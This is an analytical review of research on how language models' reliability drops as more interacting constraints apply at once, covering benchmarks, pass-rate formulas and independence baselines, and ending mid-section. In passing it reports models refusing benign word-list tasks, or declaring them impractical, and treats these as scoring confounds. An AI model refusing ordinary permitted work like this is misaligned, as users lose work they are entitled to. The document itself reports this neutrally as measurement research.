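# How language model reliability falls as the number of interacting constraints grows

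## What an interacting constraint is and how reliability is measured

Requests to a language model usually come with constraints, which are requirements or rules that a correct answer must respect, such as a word limit, a list of topics to avoid, or a rule that applies only to some customers. A model that usually respects each of several constraints on its own will often break at least one when all of them must hold in the same answer. Reliability falls partly because each added constraint is another chance to fail. It may also fall because constraints interact, meaning that meeting or applying one changes what another requires or how hard it is to meet. Research tries to measure the decline and to distinguish these two causes.

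The question matters because ordinary work combines conditions. An insurance policy has exclusions, and some exclusions have exceptions. A drug that suits a patient's infection may be wrong for their kidneys. Requests to language models also combine conditions. The real user requests in the test set of *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) average 3.5 constraints each. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) come closer to testing one constraint at a time. Prompts in the widely used benchmark IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), have one to three constraints each. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 1.54.

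### A request that grows from one constraint to six

Suppose the manager of an apartment building asks a model to write a notice telling residents that workers will shut off the water on Thursday from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. and that free drinking water will be available in the lobby. The manager then adds constraints one at a time.

1. *The notice must have exactly six sentences.* The model has to keep count, and is otherwise free.
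2. *It must contain the word "Thursday".* Almost any sensible notice would contain it anyway.
3. *The first letters of the sentences must spell SUPPLY.* Every sentence now has a fixed opening letter. SUPPLY has six letters, so a notice with seven sentences breaks this constraint and constraint 1 together.
4. *Every sentence must have at least ten words.* The notice now needs at least sixty words.
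5. *The whole notice must have at most 75 words.* Only fifteen spare words remain for six sentences, and a long opening sentence uses up room that the later ones need.
6. *If the water will be off for more than four hours, the notice must name the place to collect drinking water; otherwise it must not mention drinking water.* The model has to work out that nine to three is six hours. It then has to fit the lobby into a sentence that starts with one of the required letters and stays within the word limit.

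This notice meets all six constraints in 67 words:

> Servicing of the main pipe will interrupt your water this Thursday. Until three o'clock that afternoon, every tap in the building stays dry. Please fill kettles and pans before work begins at nine o'clock. Pick up free drinking water from the lobby throughout the day. Leave all taps closed so that nothing floods when pressure returns. You can call the caretaker on extension twelve with any questions.

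Now suppose the work will end at noon instead, which changes what several constraints require of the text. The shut-off lasts three hours, so the sentence about the lobby breaks constraint 6. Deleting it leaves five sentences whose first letters spell SUPLY, which breaks constraints 1 and 3. The model has to replace it with a sentence about something else that begins with P and has at least ten words.

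The constraint count, written *k*, is the number of constraints that apply at once in one case. For the finished notice, *k* is six. The count depends partly on how a researcher divides up a request. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives a sample prompt with *k* = 4 in which "exactly 3 paragraphs, each containing at least 2 sentences" is a single constraint. Another researcher could reasonably count it as two, so comparisons of *k* between benchmarks are rough.

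### Two pass rates

Suppose a model writes four answers to the manager's six-constraint request. Answer A meets all six constraints. Answer B has seven sentences, answer C has 82 words, and answer D leaves out the lobby.

| Answer | Six sentences | "Thursday" | SUPPLY | Ten words each | At most 75 words | Drinking water | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
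| B | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | no |
| C | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | no |
| D | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers satisfy, here 20 out of 24, or 83%. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint, here one out of four, or 25%.

Vasileva writes the two rates as formulas. Take *m* answers with *k* constraints each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if answer *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then:

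per-constraint pass rate = (1 / *mk*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

all-pass rate = (1 / *m*) × Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The symbol Π means multiplication over all *k* constraints, so one failure makes the whole answer's score zero. A near miss counts as a failure under both formulas, so a 48-word answer fails a constraint that requires exactly 50 words.

Neither rate determines the other. If all four failures in the table were in one answer, the per-constraint pass rate would still be 83%, but the all-pass rate would be 75%. If each answer had one failure, the all-pass rate would be zero. Researchers therefore compare the observed all-pass rate with an independence baseline, the rate they would expect if failures on different constraints were unrelated.

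The two rates can differ widely. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on IFEval in November 2023, it satisfied 83.6% of individual constraints and every constraint in 76.9% of prompts. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit software and run commands, on 358 tasks with about eight constraints each. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of individual constraints but met all of them on only 19.0% of tasks. The rate of meeting every constraint matters more to a developer who rejects any change that touches a forbidden file than to a person who will edit a draft anyway.

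Papers name these two rates differently, and "prompt-level" accuracy has two meanings. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, call the rates constraint-level and task-level, while Zhou and colleagues call them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. Purpura and colleagues also report a "prompt-level" accuracy, but their formula gives the share of a prompt's constraints that the answer meets, which is a per-constraint rate. When requests have different numbers of constraints, the result also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a model meets the only constraint in one request and three of the nine in another. Pooling all the constraints, as Xu and colleagues do, gives four out of ten, or 40%, while averaging the two requests' rates gives 67%.

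In program-checked scoring, a fixed computer test decides whether an answer meets each constraint, for example by counting words or searching for "Thursday". The test always gives the same answer the same verdict, but it can be too literal. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple text match could fail a required closing phrase only because the model had put it in bold. No such program can decide whether a notice sounds friendly or suits elderly readers. For constraints like these, researchers use a model judge, a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict on each constraint. Model judges also make errors, notably in counting.

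### Five relations between constraints

Two constraints are *unrelated* when meeting one leaves the other as hard as it was. The word "Thursday" and the ten-word minimum are unrelated.

Other constraints depend on the same feature of the answer. The six-sentence rule and SUPPLY both depend on the number of sentences. Three types of constraint in Vasileva's benchmark fix this number: a stated count, an acrostic like SUPPLY, and a hidden word spelled by the initial letters of each sentence's last word. An extra sentence breaks every one of these that is present. The dependence can also help, because a model that gets the count right has made progress on all of them.

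A relation is *conditional* when one rule decides whether another applies. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so even a flawless English description of it fails. A constraint whose condition is false does not apply, so it does not add to *k*. Wen and colleagues examined 300 requests from individual users of a large chat service and 300 from business users, and found conditional and nested structures mainly in the business requests. *AGENTIF* (2025) classified the constraints in about 100 instructions from real applications and recorded whether each constraint takes effect only under some condition.

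Constraints can be *competing but jointly satisfiable*, like the ten-word minimum and the 75-word limit. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a detailed technical explanation of quantum computing within 200 words. A model can fail by writing too much or explaining too little. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls this a soft conflict and gives a harsher example, a request to write at least 300 words without repeating any.

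*Contradictory* constraints have no correct answer. Vasileva pairs a ban on the letter "e" with a requirement to use the word "telephone". A contradiction can also arise from three constraints together. If the manager cut the word limit from 75 to 50, the notice would be impossible to write, because six sentences of ten words need sixty words. Any two of those three constraints can be met together, so a check that only compares pairs would miss the contradiction.

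The relation between two constraints depends on their numbers as well as their kind. In the same example, with six sentences required, a limit of 500 words hardly affects the ten-word minimum per sentence, a limit of 75 competes with it, and a limit of 50 contradicts it.

When constraints contradict each other, the all-pass rate is always zero, so it is more useful to measure which constraint the model violates. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that adding a conflicting constraint significantly lowered how often models satisfied the original one. A request can also state which constraint takes priority. Zhu and colleagues include such cases and count the agent as passing if it satisfies the higher-priority constraint, even at the expense of the other.

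All five relations are properties of the request. To measure how a particular model handles them, Zhao and colleagues propose sampling eleven answers to one request and comparing how well all the answers satisfy constraint B with how well B is satisfied among only those that satisfy constraint A. If B does worse in that group, A interferes with B; if B does better, A enhances it; if there is little difference, A is neutral towards it. Eleven answers is a small sample for such an estimate. Zhao and colleagues also treat the influence of A on B as distinct from the influence of B on A, but for pass-or-fail constraints their formula gives the same number in both directions. It can therefore show that two constraints are linked, but not which of them affects the other.

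### More constraints and more interaction

The number of constraints, *k*, and the amount of interaction between them are different variables. A request with ten unrelated constraints has a higher *k* than the manager's notice but less interaction. Many benchmarks change both at once, because each added constraint can interact with all the existing ones. The number of possible pairs rises from one with two constraints to 15 with six and 45 with ten.

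Work by Elder and colleagues illustrates how easily the two get mixed up. They gave models lists of two to ten format instructions and computed a conflict score for each list. For each score, they had a model attempt every pair of instructions separately, counted the responses that broke at least one instruction in the pair, and divided the total across all pairs by the number of instructions in the list. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten. Elder and colleagues conclude that inherent conflicts explain part of the fall in performance on longer lists.

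But the score would rise with list length even if no pair became harder. A list of *k* instructions contributes *k*(*k* − 1) terms to the sum, counting each pair in both orders, and dividing by *k* leaves a score that grows in proportion to *k* − 1. Dividing the published averages by *k* − 1 gives 0.24, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23 for lists of two, four, six, eight and ten. The average pair therefore conflicted no more on the long lists than on the short ones, as expected, since Elder and colleagues made the short lists by deleting instructions at random from the long ones. The score also treats a pair as conflicting when one of its instructions is hard on its own.

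Filtering can have the opposite effect. Vasileva's software draws constraints at random from a pool of 36 types and discards combinations that it can show to be impossible. It rejected about 32% of combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve. The model is tested only on the remaining lists. Those with twelve constraints are unusually compatible, so a decline measured on them is weak evidence about lists whose constraints clash.

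*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the variables. Models draft documents from an outline, and each constraint applies to only one section. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document, while keeping the number in a section fixed, barely changed leading models' scores on that section. The average drop per step was 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. A second kind of task has no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text. These tasks have about a tenth as many constraints, yet GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on them, compared with 0.96 on the outlined documents, where the score is a weighted share of constraints met.

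For strong models, then, the total number of constraints is a poor guide to difficulty, and the number that apply to the same stretch of text matters a great deal. However, the comparison does not isolate interaction, because only one of the two kinds of task supplies an outline. GPT-5 nano scored higher on the tasks without an outline, at 0.71 against 0.59.

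## How separate failures combine

Even unrelated constraints become hard to satisfy together when there are enough of them. To find out whether constraints interact, a researcher first needs to know how far the all-pass rate would fall without any interaction.

### The independence baseline

If failures on different constraints are unrelated, the chance of meeting all the constraints is the product of their separate pass rates. For *k* constraints with pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ:

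independence baseline = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If every constraint has the same pass rate *p*, the baseline is *p*ᵏ.

| Pass rate of each constraint | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% |

The values fall along each row because each added constraint gives the answer another way to fail, even though no constraint has become harder. A model that breaks each of ten constraints 5% of the time still breaks at least one of them in 40% of its answers. Small improvements also compound, so raising *p* from 95% to 99% more than doubles the baseline at twenty constraints.

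*SWE-IF* (2025), which tests coding models on requests with several instructions, attributes a steep fall in its results to this multiplication. Even the best models scored below 90% with one instruction, and most advanced models scored below 50% with three or more. But by multiplication alone, a model that passes one instruction 90% of the time would pass three 73% of the time. Its three-instruction score would fall below 50% only if its single-instruction rate were under about 79%. If a model starts higher and still falls below 50% with three instructions, something else must also be lowering its score.

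### Load, correlation and interaction

The real curve can depart from the baseline because of load, correlation or interaction. The table below starts from a 95% pass rate and adds one of these effects at a time, using invented effect sizes.

| All-pass rate | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, constant pass rate | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| Load: each added constraint leaves 99% of the previous pass rate | 63.3% | 24.2% | 0.8% |
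| Correlation: 3% of answers fail every constraint | 87.4% | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| Interaction: one pair clashes, and 60% of answers meet both | 51.4% | 39.8% | 23.8% |

A load effect is a fall in the pass rate of a given constraint when others join it. In the load row, the per-constraint pass rate at *k* = 10 is still 87%, which looks harmless, but the all-pass rate is down to 24%. If a constraint alone passes at rate *p* and each added constraint leaves a fraction *r* of the previous rate, then:

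all-pass rate = (*p* × *r*ᵏ⁻¹)ᵏ = *p*ᵏ × *r*ᵏ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

The exponent on *r* grows roughly with the square of *k*, so even a small load effect eventually does more damage than accumulation.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested how accuracy changes with the number of rules when the rules cannot interact. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so applying one did not affect the others. Across 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still became less accurate as the number of rules grew. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the density of words to replace was highest.

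If failures are independent and the pass rate per constraint stays constant as constraints are added, the all-pass rate at ten constraints should be the square of the rate at five. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models from 2024 and early 2025 the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. In one set of program-checked results, the all-pass rate was 57.4% at five instructions and 21.3% at ten, below the 33% expected from squaring 57.4%. If failures were independent, these results imply that the pass rate per constraint fell from 89% to 86%.

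Correlation can change the all-pass rate without changing any single pass rate. In the correlation row, 3% of answers fail everything, perhaps because the model refused the request, and the remaining failures are unrelated. Each constraint still passes 95% of the time. The all-pass rate is higher than the baseline because many of the failures fall in the same few answers. For pass-or-fail results, the usual measure is the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when failures on two constraints are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If both constraints pass at rate *p*:

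chance that both pass = *p*² + φ × *p*(1 − *p*)

Xu and colleagues tested for this kind of clustering. All 14 models scored higher than they would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute the difference to tasks in which every constraint is hard to satisfy.

They also found no load effect, since the per-constraint pass rate stayed between 33% and 40% as constraints increased. But they kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This filter is more likely to remove combinations that are hard because of load, so the flat rate is weak evidence against a load effect.

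Compliance with two instructions can also be correlated because their meanings overlap. In answers by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, Purpura and colleagues found a correlation of 0.866 between following "clear purpose" and following "use unambiguous language". They call such pairs synergistic, but an answer that is clear in one respect is likely to be clear in the other whether or not giving both instructions helps.

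Interaction belongs to particular combinations of constraints. A single clashing pair lowers the whole curve by a constant proportion. If every pair clashes slightly, and each multiplies the chance of success by *c*, the damage grows with the number of pairs:

all-pass rate = *p*ᵏ × *c*ᵏ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ²

This is the same as the load curve when *c* = *r*², so we cannot tell from the shape of an all-pass curve whether a general burden or many small clashes produced it.

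A direct test of whether constraint B interferes with constraint A would compare how often a model meets A in lists that include B with how often it meets A in equally long lists without B. A correlation between the results for A and B cannot replace this test. Suppose a model asked for a detailed explanation within 200 words always keeps to the limit and always leaves out the detail. The limit causes every failure, but this effect appears only in the pass rate for detail. Neither result varies, so their correlation, φ, is undefined.

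The conflict scores from Elder and colleagues also add almost no information beyond the pass rates. When given two instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed about 88% of individual instructions. If failures at that rate were independent, about 23% of answers would break at least one instruction, which is close to the average conflict score of 0.24. Showing a conflict would require comparing the score with results for each instruction given alone.

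### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026) measures how reliability changes as the number of constraints rises from one to twelve. It uses 36 types of constraint, from including given words to writing sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, and a program checks each one. Software draws the constraints for each list, shuffles their order, and chooses details such as a word count from the same ranges regardless of list length, so that longer lists do not also contain stricter versions of each constraint.

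Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts. Of these, 444 were deliberately impossible and were analyzed separately. The rest produced 314,108 constraint checks. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

Vasileva fitted the average per-constraint pass rate with a simple formula:

per-constraint pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

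Each added constraint reduces the pass rate to about 92% of its previous value. The fit used only the results for *k* = 1 to 8 and predicted those for *k* = 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-pass rate fell much faster, by nearly a third with each added constraint, following the curve e⁻⁰·³⁷⁶ᵏ + 0.003. The table compares the two fitted curves with the independence baseline.

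| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted per-constraint pass rate | 72.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Fitted all-pass rate | 69.0% | 22.5% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Per-constraint pass rate to the power *k* | 72.0% | 10.1% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

Models varied widely around these averages. Each added constraint left DeepSeek V4 Pro with 72% of its previous per-constraint pass rate and Claude Opus 4.7 with 98%, the lowest and highest shares of any model. The all-pass rate first fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Pass rates fell about twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about vocabulary.

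Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent and that the collapse comes from accumulation, not from interference between constraints. This conclusion is based on φ coefficients for 601 pairs of constraint types, calculated for each model among prompts with the same *k*. After taking each pair's median across models, Vasileva found a mean φ of 0.067. More than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero, and only one was below −0.05.

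The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. An exact sentence count and an acrostic, which both fix the number of sentences, had a φ of 0.50. Two constraints on the numbers in a text had a φ of 0.49. Pairs that depend on a common feature had an average absolute φ of 0.113, compared with 0.058 for other pairs. Grouping the constraints by linguistic type, such as structural or lexical, made no significant difference.

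Shared features therefore explain the strongest correlations, but not most of the correlation overall. In Vasileva's grouping, about four-fifths of the possible pairs have no feature in common, yet those pairs still tend to fail together. A problem that spoils a whole answer, such as a refusal, would produce this pattern.

### Are the failures nearly independent?

At *k* = 8, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints. If they had met each constraint independently at that rate, 0.08% of cases would have passed all eight. In fact 5.7% did, about 75 times as many.

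Part of the gap comes from pooling strong and weak models. Suppose two models each face eight constraints and fail on them independently. Model A meets each constraint 90% of the time, so it meets all eight in 43% of cases. Model B meets each constraint 10% of the time and practically never meets all eight. Their average all-pass rate is about 21.5%. Their average per-constraint pass rate is 50%, and raising that to the eighth power gives only 0.4%. The actual average is more than fifty times higher, even though neither model's failures are correlated.

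For the 15 published rates, the same calculation raises each model's rate at *k* = 8 to the eighth power and averages the results. This gives 1.5%, three-quarters of it from GPT-5.5. Correlation within models must account for much of the rest. Even weak correlations matter, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. The beta-binomial model, one of the methods that Harada and colleagues use to predict joint success, allows for such correlation by letting the pass rate vary from case to case. With a correlation (φ) of 0.067 between every pair, it raises the expected average to 2.7%.

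| Calculation at *k* = 8 | All-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled pass rate to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's pass rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with φ = 0.067 for every pair | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Results for single models avoid the pooling problem. At *k* = 5, Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of constraints, which gives an independence baseline of 33%. Its all-pass rate was at least 50%, since it first fell below half at *k* = 6. At *k* = 6, GPT-5.5 had a baseline of 40% and also met all the constraints in at least half the cases.

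A mixture of easy and hard constraint types would not by itself produce this excess. If software draws the types at random, the average product of their pass rates is no higher than the average pass rate raised to the power *k*. The benchmark's filter for incompatible combinations could group easy types together more often than chance would, but a simpler explanation is that failures cluster in the same answers. If this clustering were strong in only a few models, Vasileva's summary of φ would understate it, because the summary is a median across models and gives little weight to a minority.

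Load reduced GPT-5.5's all-pass rate far more than accumulation did. The model met 98.4% of constraints given alone. If that rate had held, accumulation would still have left an all-pass rate of 89% at *k* = 7. But its per-constraint pass rate had fallen to 83.8% by then, which lowers the baseline to 29%. The actual all-pass rate was below 50%.

Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulation alone, but the pass rates for individual constraints also fell. The φ coefficients cannot show whether they fell because longer lists are harder to follow in general or because particular constraints clash, so it is still unclear whether interaction contributes to the collapse for the strongest model in the study.

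The degree of correlation also depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, which Vasileva presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the mean φ for text was only 0.017, with 30 constraint types and 14 models. In a second task in that version, ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text, had to select items from generated scenes under up to eight constraints. There φ was 0.89, and a single factor, how well the model perceived the scene, explained 88% of the variation in joint failure.

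### The reported synergy at one constraint

Vasileva reports that models beat an independence baseline by 26.4 percentage points with one constraint (*k* = 1), and that this "synergy" shrinks to about one point at *k* = 12. But the gap at *k* = 1 can't be synergy, because with a single constraint the all-pass rate and the per-constraint pass rate are the same number.

The gap comes from the choice of baseline. The all-pass rate at *k* = 1 was 70.7%, so the baseline must have been about 44%. That is close to 42.8%, the per-constraint pass rate over all values of *k*. A pooled baseline includes failures from crowded prompts, so it is too low for short lists and too high for long ones. The shrinking gap therefore mostly reflects the load effect. Vasileva's paper also calls the synergy a base-rate artefact, after finding no sign that models work more carefully when a prompt contains hard constraints.

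### Models that seem to pass everything or nothing

DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-constraint pass rate and all-pass rate were both 22.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 42.1% and 39.4%, but Llama 3.1 405B's were 46.4% and 12.4%. Similar rates suggest that a model usually meets either all the constraints or none of them.

Vasileva attributes the close match to formatting. Models were instructed to put the final answer between two markers, which DeepSeek did in 73% of responses and Gemini in 47%. When the markers were missing, the program scored the whole response, including the model's reasoning, which could break many constraints at once.

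The two averages also weight each *k* differently. The all-pass rate counts every prompt once, while the per-constraint pass rate counts a prompt with twelve constraints twelve times. The per-constraint rate therefore gives more weight to prompts with many constraints, where models do worst. With equal numbers of prompts at each *k*, DeepSeek's published per-constraint rates would average 28% if every prompt counted once and 17% if every constraint counted once. This weighting may therefore have removed much of the gap between DeepSeek's all-pass and per-constraint rates.

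Gemini provides better evidence of clustering. At *k* = 3 it met 71.7% of constraints, which would give an all-pass rate of 37% if failures were independent, yet it passed at least half the cases. If every constraint it met at *k* = 8 were in an answer that met all eight, its all-pass rate there would be 30%. That would add two points to the 15-model average, which is most of the difference between 2.7% and 5.7%.

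Refusals also produce whole-answer failures. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals, which the benchmark scored as ordinary answers. It treated 340 safety-filter refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 as missing data, which makes the comparison between these models uneven.

### Token limits, scoring errors and discarded combinations

Most of the models could produce at most 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384 because it uses many tokens to reason before answering. The higher limit moved it from tenth place to second.

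In a comparison run for a trial of planning prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved when it had more room to reason. With each added constraint, it kept 88% of its per-constraint pass rate instead of 73%, and its all-pass rate first fell below half at *k* = 5 instead of *k* = 3. So for models that reason at length, some of the apparent load effect comes from a lack of room.

Scoring errors can create both false failures and false correlations. Vasileva's audits found that the scoring program sometimes counted tables and bullet lists as sentences, which could make several sentence rules fail together. Vasileva fixed this and two other problems before the final analysis, but a fourth remained. In a sample of answers marked as failures on a task that required putting items in order, about 27% were correct. Loopholes also inflated some pass rates. In 82% of the passes on a constraint that required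 code blocks, the blocks were empty.

Vasileva found no significant difference in average difficulty between the constraints on longer and shorter lists when each was given alone, which suggests that discarding impossible combinations did not also leave harder constraint types on the longer lists. Discarding them still biased the lists towards compatible constraints, and this bias affects both the φ coefficients and the decay curve.

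Harada and colleagues also removed instructions that were hard to combine, and Xu and colleagues discarded any task that a strong model failed eight times. All three benchmarks therefore exclude many of the combinations in which constraints would interact most strongly. The rules in a real contract or system prompt have not been filtered this way, so their all-pass rate could fall faster than these curves suggest.

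## Following many instructions in one answer

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers raised the number of instructions in a single request from five to several thousand. The measured decline in reliability depends heavily on what the instructions require and on whether the score is an average or counts only answers that meet every instruction.

FollowBench, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, begins with a simple request and adds one constraint at each of five levels. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples. A language model judged the answers and agreed with experts in 88% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 85%. Kutomanov, in a review of earlier work, notes that almost all of the 13 models tested scored lower at the fifth level than at the first. Five levels are too few to find the point at which a strong model starts to fail.

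### Up to 500 required words

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues tested many more instructions at once by making them all the same kind. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words from US company filings. A program searches for each exact word, so "accountable" does not satisfy a request for "accountability". Accuracy is the share of required words found, which is a per-constraint pass rate. Twenty models each wrote five reports at every list length, which increased in steps of ten words.

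| Words found | 10 required | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when asked to include 500 words, but it left out nearly a third of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before answering, were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o lost nearly half its accuracy within the first 100 words and Llama 4 Scout lost nearly three-quarters, and both later levelled off at low accuracy.

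On long lists, models mostly left words out instead of using a related form. When the list had 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it replaced with a related form, and o3 omitted about six.

The sudden fall in the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning models may be partly because they did less work on longer lists. With 250 required words, o4-mini took an average of 436 seconds per report and included 87% of them. With 500, it took 29 seconds and included 34%. o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens when given 500 required words, so about every third word would have had to come from the list to include them all. These models may have cut the task short instead of losing track of the list.

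Average accuracy can also be high when most reports miss at least one required word. With 100 required words, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 98.4%, or one to two missing words per report. If the misses were independent, only about 20% of its reports would contain all 100 words.

Kutomanov objects that IFScale does not hold the difficulty of an instruction constant. A bare list of the required words would satisfy every instruction, but Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected lists and incoherent reports and asked the model to try again. The model therefore has to fit all the words into one coherent report, which gets harder as the number of words grows.

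### The 2026 rerun with up to 5,000 words

Within a year, newer models were including all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words and kept lengthening the lists (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, May 2026). Arize had first rerun IFScale on three of the original models. Its accuracy figures were within 3 percentage points of the published ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words.

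GPT-5.5 did best. It included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, though its results varied more. On longer lists it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000.

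Refusals complicate the comparison. Long lists of random words often triggered Claude's safety filter, so Arize removed words that looked dangerous and retried. Its accuracy figures for Claude appear to cover only the attempts that produced a report. GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that a coherent report with so many exact terms was impractical, and Arize counted those replies as failures. Arize quotes one such reply to a list of 4,000 words, so these refusals may explain the dip at that length.

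Arize sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and its post promotes that software. The company released its code and data and said it planned to write a formal paper. The results for GPT-5.5 come from 92 calls in total, so they are better evidence of a large improvement than of an exact limit.

### Why 5,000 words can be easier than seven constraints

Vasileva tested the same model, GPT-5.5, and found that once there were seven constraints, it met all of them in fewer than half of its answers. This is compatible with Arize's result because the two tests use different scores and kinds of constraint.

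Arize's 99% is an average over words. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 requested words still lacks about 50 of them, so it fails if every word is essential. For half of such reports to be complete, the model could miss only about one word in 7,200, assuming misses are independent. With seven constraints in Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 met 83.8% of them, so it missed about one per answer, compared with about 50 per report at Arize's 99%.

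The required words were nevertheless much easier individually, at 99% compared with 84%. A required word has to appear only once, anywhere in the report, and IFScale sets no length limit, so a model can usually fit in a missing word by adding a sentence. In Vasileva's test, an added sentence could break an exact sentence count, an acrostic and a word limit at once.

Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of instructions into one file and expect a model to follow them, though it concedes that its word lists are only a proxy for other instructions. The evidence supports this conclusion for separate, simple items where a few omissions do little harm, such as a list of terms to mention, but not for rules that govern the same feature of a text or rules where a single breach spoils the result. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav that tested five models with 10 to 160 rules,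 checked by a program. By 80 rules, practically none of the answers from any model followed every rule.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

People often add requirements during a conversation. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF (November 2026) to test how models handle this, partly because leading models already score close to the maximum on IFEval. Each program-checked task is a conversation with 4 to 10 user messages. The first message states one constraint, and later ones may add one or two more. A strong model wrote the assistant's earlier replies in advance, so the tested model writes only the final one, which must meet every constraint.

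The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate with three constraints was about half its rate with one, compared with about a third for most models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from meeting several constraints at once. But the models also failed two-thirds of the single-constraint tasks, which make up 46% of the benchmark. Some constraints are very hard on their own. For example, 12 of the 14 models failed all of their combined 369 attempts to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The top score of 48.4% therefore doesn't measure how well models combine constraints they can already meet.

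Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length on the pass rate, which rose by 0.5 percentage points per additional message, well within the margin of error. Models also met constraints from the first message as often as those from the most recent one.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, did find that accuracy declined over conversations of 50 user messages. They extracted constraints, such as a ban on pronouns, from real chats and had simulated users ask a series of questions. A model judge checked every reply against all the constraints in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first reply to the fiftieth, on average across 11 models and for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

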